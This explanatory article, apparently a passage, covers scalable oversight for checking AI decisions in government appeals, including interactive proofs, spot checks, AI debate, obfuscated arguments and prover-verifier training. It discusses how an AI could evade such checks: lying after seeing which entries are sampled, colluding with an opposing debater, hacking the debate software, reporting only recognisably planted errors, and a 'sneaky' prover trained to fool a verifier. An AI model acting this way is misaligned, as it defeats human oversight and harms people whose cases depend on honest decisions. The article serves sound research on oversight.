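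Take the formula *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *xy* + 3*y*. Its values at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are 0, 2, 3 and 6, so the total is 11. The prover and verifier do all their arithmetic modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101. (In practice the modulus is a prime number larger than any possible total, so the remainder settles what the total is.)

1. The prover claims that the total is 11.
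2. The prover sends the expression 5*X* + 3. An honest prover gets this by leaving *x* open and adding over *y*: *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1) = 2*X* + (3*X* + 3). The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and checks that the results, 3 and 8, add up to 11.
3. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 100 and gets 10. The expression gives 5 × 10 + 3 = 53, so the prover now has to show that *g*(10, 0) + *g*(10, 1) = 53.
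4. The prover sends 20 + 13*Y*, which is *g*(10, *Y*). The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 20 and 33, add up to 53.
5. The verifier draws 7. The expression gives 20 + 91 = 111, which leaves a remainder of 10. The verifier then computes *g*(10, 7) = 20 + 70 + 21 = 111 for itself, gets the same remainder, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a total of 12. It cannot send 5*X* + 3, because that line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. It has to send a different line, such as 6*X* + 3, where 3 + 9 = 12. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible numbers, and these two agree only at 0. When the verifier draws 10, the false line gives 63 instead of the correct 53. The prover then needs a second line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 63, such as 20 + 23*Y*, which also agrees with the true line only at 0. When the verifier draws 7, this line gives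 181, which leaves a remainder of 80 when divided by 101. The verifier computes the correct value, 10, and rejects the claim.

The prover can avoid detection only if one of the two draws lands on the single number where its line is right. The chance is at most 1/101 + 1/101 = 2/101, or about 2%, whatever lines it chooses. In general, if the formula has *v* variables, no variable appears to a higher power than *d*, and the modulus is the prime *p*, a false total passes the check with probability at most *vd*/*p*.

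Adding the four numbers directly would have been easier in this example. But with 40 variables the sum has about a trillion terms, and the exchange takes only 40 rounds. If every term is 0 or 1, a prime of about two trillion is a large enough modulus. If, in addition, no variable is raised to a power above one, a false total passes the check at most about once in 50 billion attempts. A panel would leave the arithmetic to a computer, which could be any cheap machine the panel trusts.

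### What human judgment does to the proof

In the last step, the verifier could compute *g*(10, 7) itself because it had the formula, which can be evaluated at any number even though *x* was only meant to be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that the value depends on whether a reasonable person would call a claimant's home suitable for her, where *x* is 1 if she can climb stairs and 0 if she cannot. People can judge the home in either of those cases, but they have no way to judge how suitable it would be if *x* were 10.

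Government decisions involve many judgments like this. The theory represents them with a *human-judgment oracle*, a function that takes a written question and returns yes or no. The prover and verifier can both question it, but neither has a formula for its answers. In the model, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the proofs treat its answers as correct, though real reviewers make mistakes.

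An interactive proof *relativises* if its guarantees hold for every possible oracle. Nobody can write down how people judge suitability or reasonableness, so a proof that worked only for oracles with some special structure might fail when the oracle is human judgment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have argued that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because the two classes almost certainly differ when the oracle's answers are random.

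Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved a more damaging result in cryptography, in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. (ROM stands for random oracle model, where the oracle's answers are random.) For any *t*, there are computations of *t* steps for which no exchange with a prover lets the verifier check the result with far fewer than *t* questions to the oracle. This holds even if the verifier has plenty of time for other work, the messages are long, and the prover's computing power is limited.

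The reason is easiest to see in an artificial case. Suppose a verdict depends on whether the number of yeses among 1,000 yes-or-no judgments is odd, so that one false answer reverses it. A panel that rechecks 900 of the judgments still has a one in ten chance of missing the false one. Cross-examining the decider does not help, because the other 999 answers contain no information about the false one.

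Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a single question is enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, because the verifier can then ask about values such as 10 and 7. Any database can be converted into that form, though a person's judgment cannot. The conversion might help with a claim about millions of payroll records, provided that someone the panel trusts computes the polynomial's values from the real register.

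One way around the obstacle is to have a second AI system argue against the first. Chen and colleagues instead use a single prover and limit the kind of decision it has to defend.

### The arithmetic of spot checks

Suppose a plan for a care home has to meet 50 requirements, each a matter of human judgment, and the decider reports that it meets them all. The panel picks requirements at random and judges them for itself. If the plan breaks only one, each check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. If the panel could pick the same requirement more than once, it would need 149 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the broken one, so it would do better to judge all 50. If it never picked the same requirement twice, it would still need 48.

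When a fraction *ε* of the answers is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks miss every wrong answer is (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. Getting this chance below 5% takes about 3/*ε* checks. If every unacceptable plan broke at least 10% of the requirements, 29 checks would be enough, or 22 if no requirement were checked twice.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection |
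|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula does not depend on the total number of requirements. If 10% of a plan's 50,000 requirements were broken, 29 checks would still have a 95% chance of finding at least one broken requirement.

Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever no more than a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false verdict then has to rest on a larger share of wrong answers, which makes them easy to find by sampling. But sampling alone is not enough. The decider might make up its list of answers after seeing which ones the panel had drawn, or the list might not actually lead to the verdict. Their simplest protocol deals with both problems:

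1. The decider works through the whole decision and lists every judgment it relied on, with the answer.
2. It sends the panel a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. If it changes an entry later, the fingerprint no longer matches.
3. It proves that the listed answers, taken at face value, lead to the verdict. Standard methods work here, because the answers are now written down and this step needs no human judgment.
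4. The panel draws 2/*ε* entries at random. The decider reveals them, and the panel puts each question to a person. It rejects the verdict if any answer differs.

If more than a fraction *ε* of the list is wrong, the panel has a less than 14% chance of missing every wrong entry, and repeating the process lowers that chance. With *ε* at 10%, each run takes 20 human judgments. The third step matters most when later questions depend on earlier answers, because without it the panel could not tell whether the decider had asked the right questions.

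A fingerprint protects the panel only if the decider cannot break the cryptography, which is an awkward assumption about a superhuman system. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold even if the decider has unlimited computing power. These require more work from the verifier as the computation grows, and more spot checks when judgments build on one another in many layers.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the fingerprint with rewinding, which a reviewer can do to an AI system but not to a human witness. The reviewer saves the system's state just after it has computed its list, asks about one entry, then restores that state and asks about another. The system has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. The number of human judgments is still on the order of 1/*ε*, and the method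 needs no cryptography. They consider avoiding cryptography prudent because of a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which would also lead to a faster attack on a widely used form of encryption. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes anywhere the reviewer does not also restore, such as an outside database it can write to during the hearing.

Guan and colleagues tested this on a computation with up to 67 million oracle questions. The oracle was an image classifier that took six pixels of a handwritten digit and output whether the digit was, say, a 7. The computation's result was the majority vote over many such outputs. The verifier typically needed about 76 questions to push the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. The protocol made the prover take about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The verifier saved time overall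 only when the computation had more than about seven million questions.

The protocol needed so few questions because the votes were lopsided. By the formula above, roughly 30% of the answers would have had to change to reverse the result. With that margin, the verifier could have found the majority without a prover by sampling a few hundred glimpses at random. The experiment shows that the protocol runs at a reasonable speed, but not that it can settle a question the verifier could not have settled alone.

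### Which verdicts survive a few wrong judgments?

How much a reviewer can establish therefore depends on whether real decisions are robust. Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume they are when people supply the answers. People make mistakes, so a verdict that one mistaken answer could reverse would not mean much.

The law often produces such verdicts. If a benefit requires a claimant to meet twelve conditions, one wrong judgment changes the outcome. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This guards against honest mistakes, but much less against a decider that chooses where to put its false answers. Suppose five people judge each of the twelve conditions, giving 60 answers. Three false answers, 5% of the list, are enough to reverse the majority on one condition.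 The panel would need 59 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one of them, so it would be easier to ask one person about each of the twelve conditions.

Robustness is more plausible when a verdict combines many judgments, none of them decisive. Suppose the decider has read 40,000 responses to a planning consultation and reports that 70% oppose the scheme. For there to be no majority against it, at least 20% of the decider's labels would have to be wrong, and 14 checks would probably reveal that. As with the digits, though, the panel could simply read a random sample of responses. A prover becomes useful when the judgments feed into a long calculation that no sample could reproduce, such as scoring thousands of sites on many criteria and then planning a hospital network around the scores. Even then, if two plans score almost the same, a few wrong judgments could change which one wins.

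Small honest errors are also a problem. The protocol assumes that an honest decider lists exactly the answers that people would give, but in practice it would probably predict only most of them. Suppose it gets 1% wrong and its verdict is correct. A panel that makes 29 checks and rejects the verdict after any mismatch would reject it 25% of the time. The same panel would reject 95% of verdicts in which 10% of the answers were wrong, so it would be less than four times as likely to reject such a wrong verdict as a correct one. If the decider errs in 5% of appealed cases, that ratio has to exceed 19 for appeals to reduce errors.

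The panel can fix this by checking more entries and tolerating a few mismatches. If it makes 100 checks and rejects a verdict only when it finds five or more mismatches, it rejects about 98% of verdicts with 10% wrong answers and about 0.3% of verdicts with 1% wrong answers. This takes more than three times as many human judgments, and it works only if an honest decider's error rate is clearly lower than the rate needed to produce a false verdict.

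Nobody has yet measured how robust real decisions are. Chen and colleagues list this as an open question, along with the more basic question of whether real decisions can be described fully enough for their method to apply. In their model, the verifier has a full description of the computation and only lacks the time to carry it out. The panel would need a written procedure that sets out which judgments matter and how they combine into a verdict. Some decisions under detailed regulations might come close. But if a decider stops someone's benefits because of a pattern in her file that nobody has broken down into separate judgments, the panel has no list of judgments to sample from.

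## What changes when a second AI argues the other side?

Random checks find an error only by luck, but a second AI system could search for it. Suppose a decider stops a woman's benefits, claiming that nothing in her 3,000-page medical history shows she cannot work. The panel has no time to read the file, but a rival system reads it and points to page 1,204, where a specialist wrote that she could not stand for ten minutes because of her hip. The decider replies that a surgeon has since replaced the hip. The rival answers that the surgeon replaced the left hip, and the specialist was writing about the right one. The panel can settle this by comparing two pages.

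### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed contests like this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train and supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge picks the winner based on who gave the most true and useful information. Neither has to defend an answer they think is wrong, and they may give the same one. In an appeal, Alice would be the decider and Bob would either attack her decision or concede that it was right.

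The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both debaters do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question, not something they have shown in general.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. A complete defence of the benefits decision would have to answer every page that Bob might raise, but he raises only the most damaging one. If he is good at picking it and his objection fails, the others would probably have failed too. Similarly, a novice who cannot judge a move in Go can watch two experts play and count the score at the end.

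Irving and colleagues tested debate on a small scale with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it named 59.4% of the digits correctly. When two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters could not lie about the colour of a pixel. Irving and colleagues stress that debate works only if the evidence shown to the judge is genuine, so a tribunal would need assurance that what it is shown of page 1,204 is genuine too.

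### How far debate reaches

A weak judge can settle a very large question, such as how many prime numbers there are below one million. The true count is 78,498. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. The judge asks her to split the total, and she reports 41,538 in the lower half of the range and 36,961 in the upper half. The true count for the upper half is 36,960, so Bob picks that half and Alice has to split it again. After about 20 rounds they have narrowed the dispute to one number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and make one test. For all the numbers below 10¹⁰⁰, which no computer could list, about 333 rounds would be enough if the debaters somehow knew the counts.

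The same method works for a long computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob picks the half that he thinks contains a mistake. They keep halving until a single step remains, and the judge checks it. This is one way to see why debate reaches PSPACE. A computation with a polynomial amount of memory may take exponentially many steps, but a polynomial number of halvings is enough to reduce it to one step.

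Irving and colleagues prove the result by analyzing the debate's turns. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*, …) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice after hearing question *q* and the statements *x*, *y* and so on.

- With one statement by Alice, she can win if there is an *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. That is the definition of NP, with *x* as the certificate.
- With one reply by Bob, she can win only if there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every *y*.
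- Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debates cover exactly PSPACE.

Unlike the single-prover proof for PSPACE, debate still works when the computation includes human judgments. Bob's choices lead to one ordinary step of the computation, and if that step is to decide whether a home suits a claimant who cannot climb stairs, the judge asks a person. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use this advantage in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* to design debates that need only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

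### Checking one step in a million

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how many bits a judge has to read to reach the right verdict. They consider computations made of elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into a new one, for example by giving 1 only if both are 1. Everyone knows the sequence of steps in advance. The debate then uses a form of *cross-examination*:

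1. Alice writes down the result of every step. The last result is her verdict.
2. Bob either accepts the verdict or gives the number of one step whose result does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge reads that number, looks up the step's result and its two inputs, and checks the step.
4. If the step is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's verdict is false, at least one step must be wrong, because correct steps from true facts lead to a true verdict. If every step is correct, any step Bob picks will pass.

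For a computation of *s* steps, Bob's number takes log₂ *s* bits, and the judge reads three more bits to check the step. The total is log₂ *s* + 3, or 23 bits for 2²⁰ (about a million) steps. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. This total is close to the best possible, because a judge needs at least log₂ *n* bits if the verdict depends on all *n* bits of the input.

Reading 23 bits may still take a while. In an appeal, the step Bob picks might be a judgment about whether a flat is suitable, and whoever makes it might have to visit the flat. But the panel faces only one such question, whereas the spot checks in the care home example required dozens.

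The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for a computation of a million steps, since any two modern computers could carry it out and compare results. But the paper's broader result, that a judge can settle every question in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, depends heavily on the assumption, because the debaters may have to play perfectly in a game that no physical computer could analyse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power as an open problem.

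### When neither side can find the mistake

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that limited power causes trouble even in debates between people. In *Debate update*, they illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She picks a number *X* and splits her claim into two, that no factor is below *X* and that no factor is above *X*. Bob knows that one of these is false, but he cannot tell which without factoring RSA-2048. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose too, and after many rounds he will almost certainly be attacking a true statement.

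This is an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument broken into so many plausible steps that nobody can find the flaw with a feasible amount of effort. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to build one. A debater defending a doubtful answer picks a related sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they had studied.

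Honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for comparison, and two of them had about 30 parts each with less than half of the detail filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of the answer before siding with the honest debater on a single part.

The judge has no good rule for these cases. If Bob loses whenever he fails to find the flaw, obfuscated arguments win. But if he can win by saying there must be a flaw somewhere, he can defeat any long argument, even a correct one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it, should its conclusion be false. The argument must be either small enough to search or so robust that its conclusion could be false only if many steps were wrong.

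Suppose a health authority closes a hospital because of thousands of linked forecasts about patients, staff and travel times. A second AI argues against the closure. Its own model, which has usually been right, predicts that the closure will cause deaths, but the AI cannot find which forecast is wrong. A panel judging this debate would have little basis for a ruling.

### Writing everything out

The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues deals with this by forbidding Alice to leave anything out. She has to write her argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob can predict how people would judge each step, so he can read the whole argument and point to a false step. The judge then checks only that step.

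If checking the whole argument takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs at most about *T* log *T* steps of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is called *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. In the simplest version, the judge needs only one human judgment.

People do not always agree, so a second version of the protocol lets their answers vary. In an example about a review of research on caffeine and learning, Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it contains a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls people and compares the result with her estimate. The number of people polled does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can be enormous. With the constants in the published protocol, even a computation that barely reacts to small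 changes in people's answers would need a poll of about 20 million people, because the estimate has to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. Someone could probably reduce that figure.

The main drawback is the length of the argument. An AI system may reach a conclusion in a few steps using patterns learned from vast amounts of data, and a justification in human terms might be too long even for the system to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, examines a tempting shortcut. Suppose Alice's reasoning has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person would take another 1,000. The full text would have a million steps. Alice could instead write only the first 1,000, let Bob pick one, and expand that one, for a total of 2,000.

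But now Bob has to know which of the first 1,000 steps is false, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. The follow-up suggests that Bob could ask Alice to solve similar problems to which he secretly knows the answer. For factoring, he could multiply two large primes and ask her for the factors. If she cannot find them, the judge has reason to doubt her claim that a range contains no factors of RSA-2048. This method works only for some kinds of problem.

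### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shortcut but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. The paper first appeared in 2025, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in its main theorem. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice splits her claim into parts and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. She then splits that part, and they continue until a person judges one small question. Alice gains points if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if he was wrong in the other.

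Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of being right and gaining 0.1 points, and a 10% chance of having picked the false part and losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. A liar who does not know where her own mistake is can no longer gain from Bob's uncertainty, as she could in the earlier protocols.

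When Alice is honest, Bob can cast doubt on her true argument by calling every part slightly uncertain. If the conclusion needs all of a hundred parts to be true, small doubts about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole. The method therefore guarantees her a win only if she can find a *stable decomposition*. A division into parts is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, however the errors are related. An argument without such a division loses even if it is true, because the judge cannot tell it apart from an obfuscated one. The error in the 2025 version came from the definition of stability.

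Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the difference grows very quickly with the number of parts. One factor in the bound is 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about a billion when q is ten. He also needs a strategy that fits the particular Alice he faces.

For appeals, the more serious limitation is that the method protects against false claims only on average over many questions. That may be enough for training, since a debater that lies on more than a small share of questions will score badly. It is much less useful to a claimant whose case is one of the exceptions.

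### Choosing the step by lot

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the averaging, so its guarantee applies to every single question. Its example is a claim that is true if most of the relevant papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, are sound and support the claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore catches a lie with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4.

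If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, one false entry would make the claim false. Checking one of the 50 at random would catch it with probability 1/50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol therefore lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, Alice loses immediately.

The general method works for any rule that combines sub-claims into a verdict. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights add up to at least 1 in every set of sub-claims where flipping all the answers would reverse the verdict. He chooses the weights with the smallest total. That total is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, *ρ*, which also measures stability. He then picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the verdict is false, Alice's wrong answers form one of those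 sets, so their weights add up to at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

In the first example, reversing the verdict takes 17 false entries, so each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and *ρ* is just under 4. In the second, each of the 50 gets a weight of 1 and *ρ* is 50.

Each sub-claim may rest on further sub-claims. Suppose each paper's soundness depends on a majority of 99 findings, and each finding on a majority of 99 observations. That makes 99³ = 970,299 observations in total. Alice answers the questions at each level, Bob picks one, and after three levels a person judges a single observation. If *ρ* is at most 4 at every level, one run catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. The panel can repeat the process until it is confident enough. The table below assumes the same margin at each level and a person who never makes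 a mistake.

| Items said to support the claim, out of 99 | Chance that one check catches a lie | Runs for 95% detection, one level | Runs for 95% detection, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 46% | 5 | 31 |
| 66 | 26% | 11 | 174 |
| 55 | 11% | 26 | about 2,300 |
| 50 | 2% | 149 | about 374,000 |

In the last row, it would be quicker to check everything Alice relies on, which is 50 items at one level or 125,000 at three.

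Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better. Suppose the argument has *d* levels, each with a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and every question at the bottom is different. To be right with probability at least 1 − *ε*, whatever the true answers are, a checker needs the answers to at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρᵈ* of those questions. For 95% reliability at three levels, the minimum is 58 answers when *ρ* is 4 and 112,500 when it is 50. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge, but the count includes questions that he answers for himself by predicting what a person would say.

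The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so each answer requires a separate question. Real judgments are probably more regular, since a person who rejects one study for lacking a control group will usually reject another for the same reason. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about its structure would allow a better protocol.

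Bob has much less to do here than in the original proposal, where he had to find the lie. He only has to understand how the parts of the argument fit together, work out the weights and make a random draw. An ordinary program could do that in simple cases. The method is close to the spot checks that Chen and colleagues designed for a single prover, except that it uses unequal weights and lets Alice break down her claim as the debate proceeds.

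### Clear decisions and close ones

Debates of this kind work well when a decision would still hold if some of the evidence were wrong. If a quarter of the evidence for closing a hospital could be wrong without changing the conclusion, a few hundred human judgments can test an argument with nearly a million parts. But if the evidence is finely balanced, Alice loses even when she is right.

A decision can have a safe margin in this sense even if it depends on one judgment. In the earlier example of the benefit with twelve conditions, if Alice grants the benefit, a single mistake could be in any of the conditions, so *ρ* is 12. If she refuses it because the claimant fails the fourth condition, only a mistake about that condition matters, so Bob always picks it and *ρ* is 1. If she refuses on three separate grounds, all three would have to be wrong for the refusal to be wrong, so checking any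 one of them is enough. *ρ* is large when a small error could be in many different places.

The refusal may still depend on a close question, such as whether the claimant can walk 200 metres, and the answer may depend on dozens of notes that point in different directions. But dozens of notes are few enough for Alice to write out her whole argument and for Bob to read all of it, as in the 2023 protocol, so the panel needs to check only the note he disputes. The panel is unable to check a close decision mainly when the argument is too large to write out and read in full, which is more likely for hospital networks than for individual benefit claims.

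Even a small case is risky if the panel makes mistakes. Suppose Alice's verdict is correct but needs all 50 of the notes she cites, and there is an independent 5% chance that the panel would misjudge each one. The chance that it would misjudge at least one is then 92%. If Bob can predict which, he can point to that note and win. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed the general question of how debate copes with wrong human answers as an open problem.

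Mistakes also add up in long arguments with a good margin. In the table's row with 66 items and three levels, a panel that errs in 1% of its judgments will disagree with a truthful Alice in 1% of runs and with a lying Alice in at least 2.7%. To keep both kinds of wrong verdict below about 5%, the panel would need roughly 650 runs instead of 174. If it errs in 5% of its judgments, it would need about 2,500. With only one level, the same lie would produce disagreement in more than a quarter of runs, so the panel could spot it easily. Shallow arguments are therefore much safer for human judges than the theory alone suggests.

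Close decisions may also be the ones people appeal most often. A tribunal that used debate would still need another way to decide them, as it would for decisions without a certificate.

### Will the second AI object?

Irving and colleagues assume that the debaters are about equally strong. If Alice is much stronger, she may tell lies that Bob cannot refute. The researchers suggest using the same model for both sides, which is easy to arrange and makes the two equal in general ability. In an appeal, though, a copy of the decider may share its blind spots. If Alice misreads a medical abbreviation, Bob will probably misread it too, and neither will point out the error. A different model might notice it but lose other arguments because it is weaker.

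The later protocols depend less on the two debaters being equally capable. An honest Bob who can read the whole argument can beat a liar of unlimited ability, and a Bob who only draws lots needs very little ability. But Bob needs access to the same evidence as his opponent. If the benefits office lets its own system search records that the claimant's system cannot see, Bob may miss a decisive page however capable he is. Speaking order could also matter. Irving and colleagues propose holding two debates, the second with the order reversed, and comparing them, which doubles the judge's work.

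The debaters also need opposing incentives. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. Under their rules, one debater's gain is always the other's loss. Opposing incentives are harder to guarantee in government than in a training program. If one company supplied both systems and could lose its contract when tribunals overturned too many decisions, it would have a reason to supply a weak Bob. Claimants would be safer if someone else chose and paid for Bob.

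If a debate is scored only as a win or a loss, a debater who expects to lose may gamble on a misleading argument, because losing that way is no worse than losing honestly. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could score debaters on a scale instead, so that a failed attempt to mislead lowers the debater's score.

Two debaters could collude even if their rewards are opposed. Two copies of one model might recognise each other and settle on a shared strategy, especially if they have objectives that training did not remove. Some protocols also need separate copies of a debater to answer independently, and these fail if the copies can exchange messages. Irving and colleagues mention a more drastic possibility, in which one debater breaks into the software that runs the debate and arranges for both sides to win. The other could defeat this by reporting the attempt, but only if it still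 prefers to win the debate honestly.

A tribunal could test for some of this by giving Bob decisions with planted errors and counting how many he reported. A low count would show that he was weak or unwilling, but a high count would be less informative, because a capable system could recognise the planted errors and report only those.

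## Can AI systems be trained to give answers that weaker judges can check?

Interactive proofs and debate rely on a prover that can write a checkable argument when its claim is true. Developers can't directly program a language model to do this, so they train it by rewarding some outputs more than others. Its arguments will be checkable only if the rewards favour checkable arguments.

### The prover-verifier game

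*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training two neural networks, a prover and a verifier, with partly opposed rewards. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The more capable prover earns one whenever the verifier answers yes, right or wrong. Both gain from a convincing proof when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by fooling the verifier.

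The game is in *equilibrium* when neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The verifier's strategy is meant to be complete and sound at equilibrium, but whether it is depends on which player has to commit first. Suppose the question is whether a claimant earned too much in any month of the past ten years, and the verifier has time to look up only one payroll entry.

- If the verifier commits first, trusting confident statements is a poor strategy, because the prover will make confident statements about everybody. The verifier does better by looking up the entry the prover names and answering yes only if it shows excess earnings. The prover's best reply is to name a real entry whenever there is one.
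- If the prover commits first, any message that varied with the truth would help the verifier answer no in the right cases. The prover does best by sending the same useless message every time.
- If they commit at the same time, the good strategy is an equilibrium, but so is one where the verifier ignores the prover.

Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits to a strategy first, before seeing the case, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The proof assumes that such a protocol exists and that the verifier can carry it out. Real training may also stop before reaching an equilibrium.

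In one small experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid but could see only part of the grid. The prover learned to send the sign's location, and the verifier learned to check it. The researchers then froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages purely to fool it, which almost never worked. The same attack worked every time against a verifier that had trained with a prover that always cooperated.

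### Training against a deceptive prover

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, brought the game to language models at OpenAI. They used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long since overtaken, and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A single model played two provers, with a prompt telling it to be either helpful or "sneaky". The verifier was a much smaller model, in the main experiment about a thousandth of the prover's size measured by training compute. Each round had two stages:

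1. The researchers trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier provers.
2. They trained the prover against that verifier. The helpful prover earned most for correct solutions with high scores, and the sneaky prover earned most for incorrect solutions with high scores.

The next verifier was then also trained on the new solutions. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find errors that the verifier missed. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones contained subtler flaws.

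The researchers also tested the solutions on people, who had played no part in this training. In the main study, 75 paid raters gave 15,983 verdicts, with a limit of 45 seconds each. When the researchers trained a prover only to reach correct answers, its solutions became hard to follow, and raters became slower and less accurate. With the helpful prover, raters became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, even though the prover now solved many more problems.

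The wrong solutions in that study were the helpful prover's failed attempts at correct ones. An appeal panel also needs to know about deliberate deception, but the evidence on it is weak. It comes from a pilot in which 10 raters became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. The raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the results, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

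Training also depended on the verifier's size, and it worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions became rambling. At equal size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

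A verifier can also learn to judge answers by their style instead of their reasoning. Under a different reward scheme, the helpful and sneaky provers developed recognisably different styles, which a verifier could probably use to tell right answers from wrong ones without checking any mathematics. Similarly, if most of the faulty decisions in the training data for a tribunal's checking software came from one regional office, the software might learn to treat that office's formatting as a sign of error.

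### The legibility tax

The checkable prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at about 20 percentage points, from 80% of problems correct to 60%.

A smaller loss of accuracy could be worthwhile in an appeals system. In the earlier example, a decider errs in 5% of appealed cases and can certify 70% of its correct decisions, and a panel with a 10% error rate redecides every other case, so about 34 of 1,000 outcomes are wrong. Suppose training for checkability doubles the decider's error rate to 10% but lets it certify 90% of its correct decisions. If no wrong decision passes the check, only 19 outcomes are wrong. But people who never appeal would face twice as many errors and get no benefit from the check.

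Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They first train a *solver* only to get correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A separate *translator* rewrites each solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The translator earns rewards for convincing solutions that keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky version of the translator earns rewards for convincing solutions that give a wrong answer.

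| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

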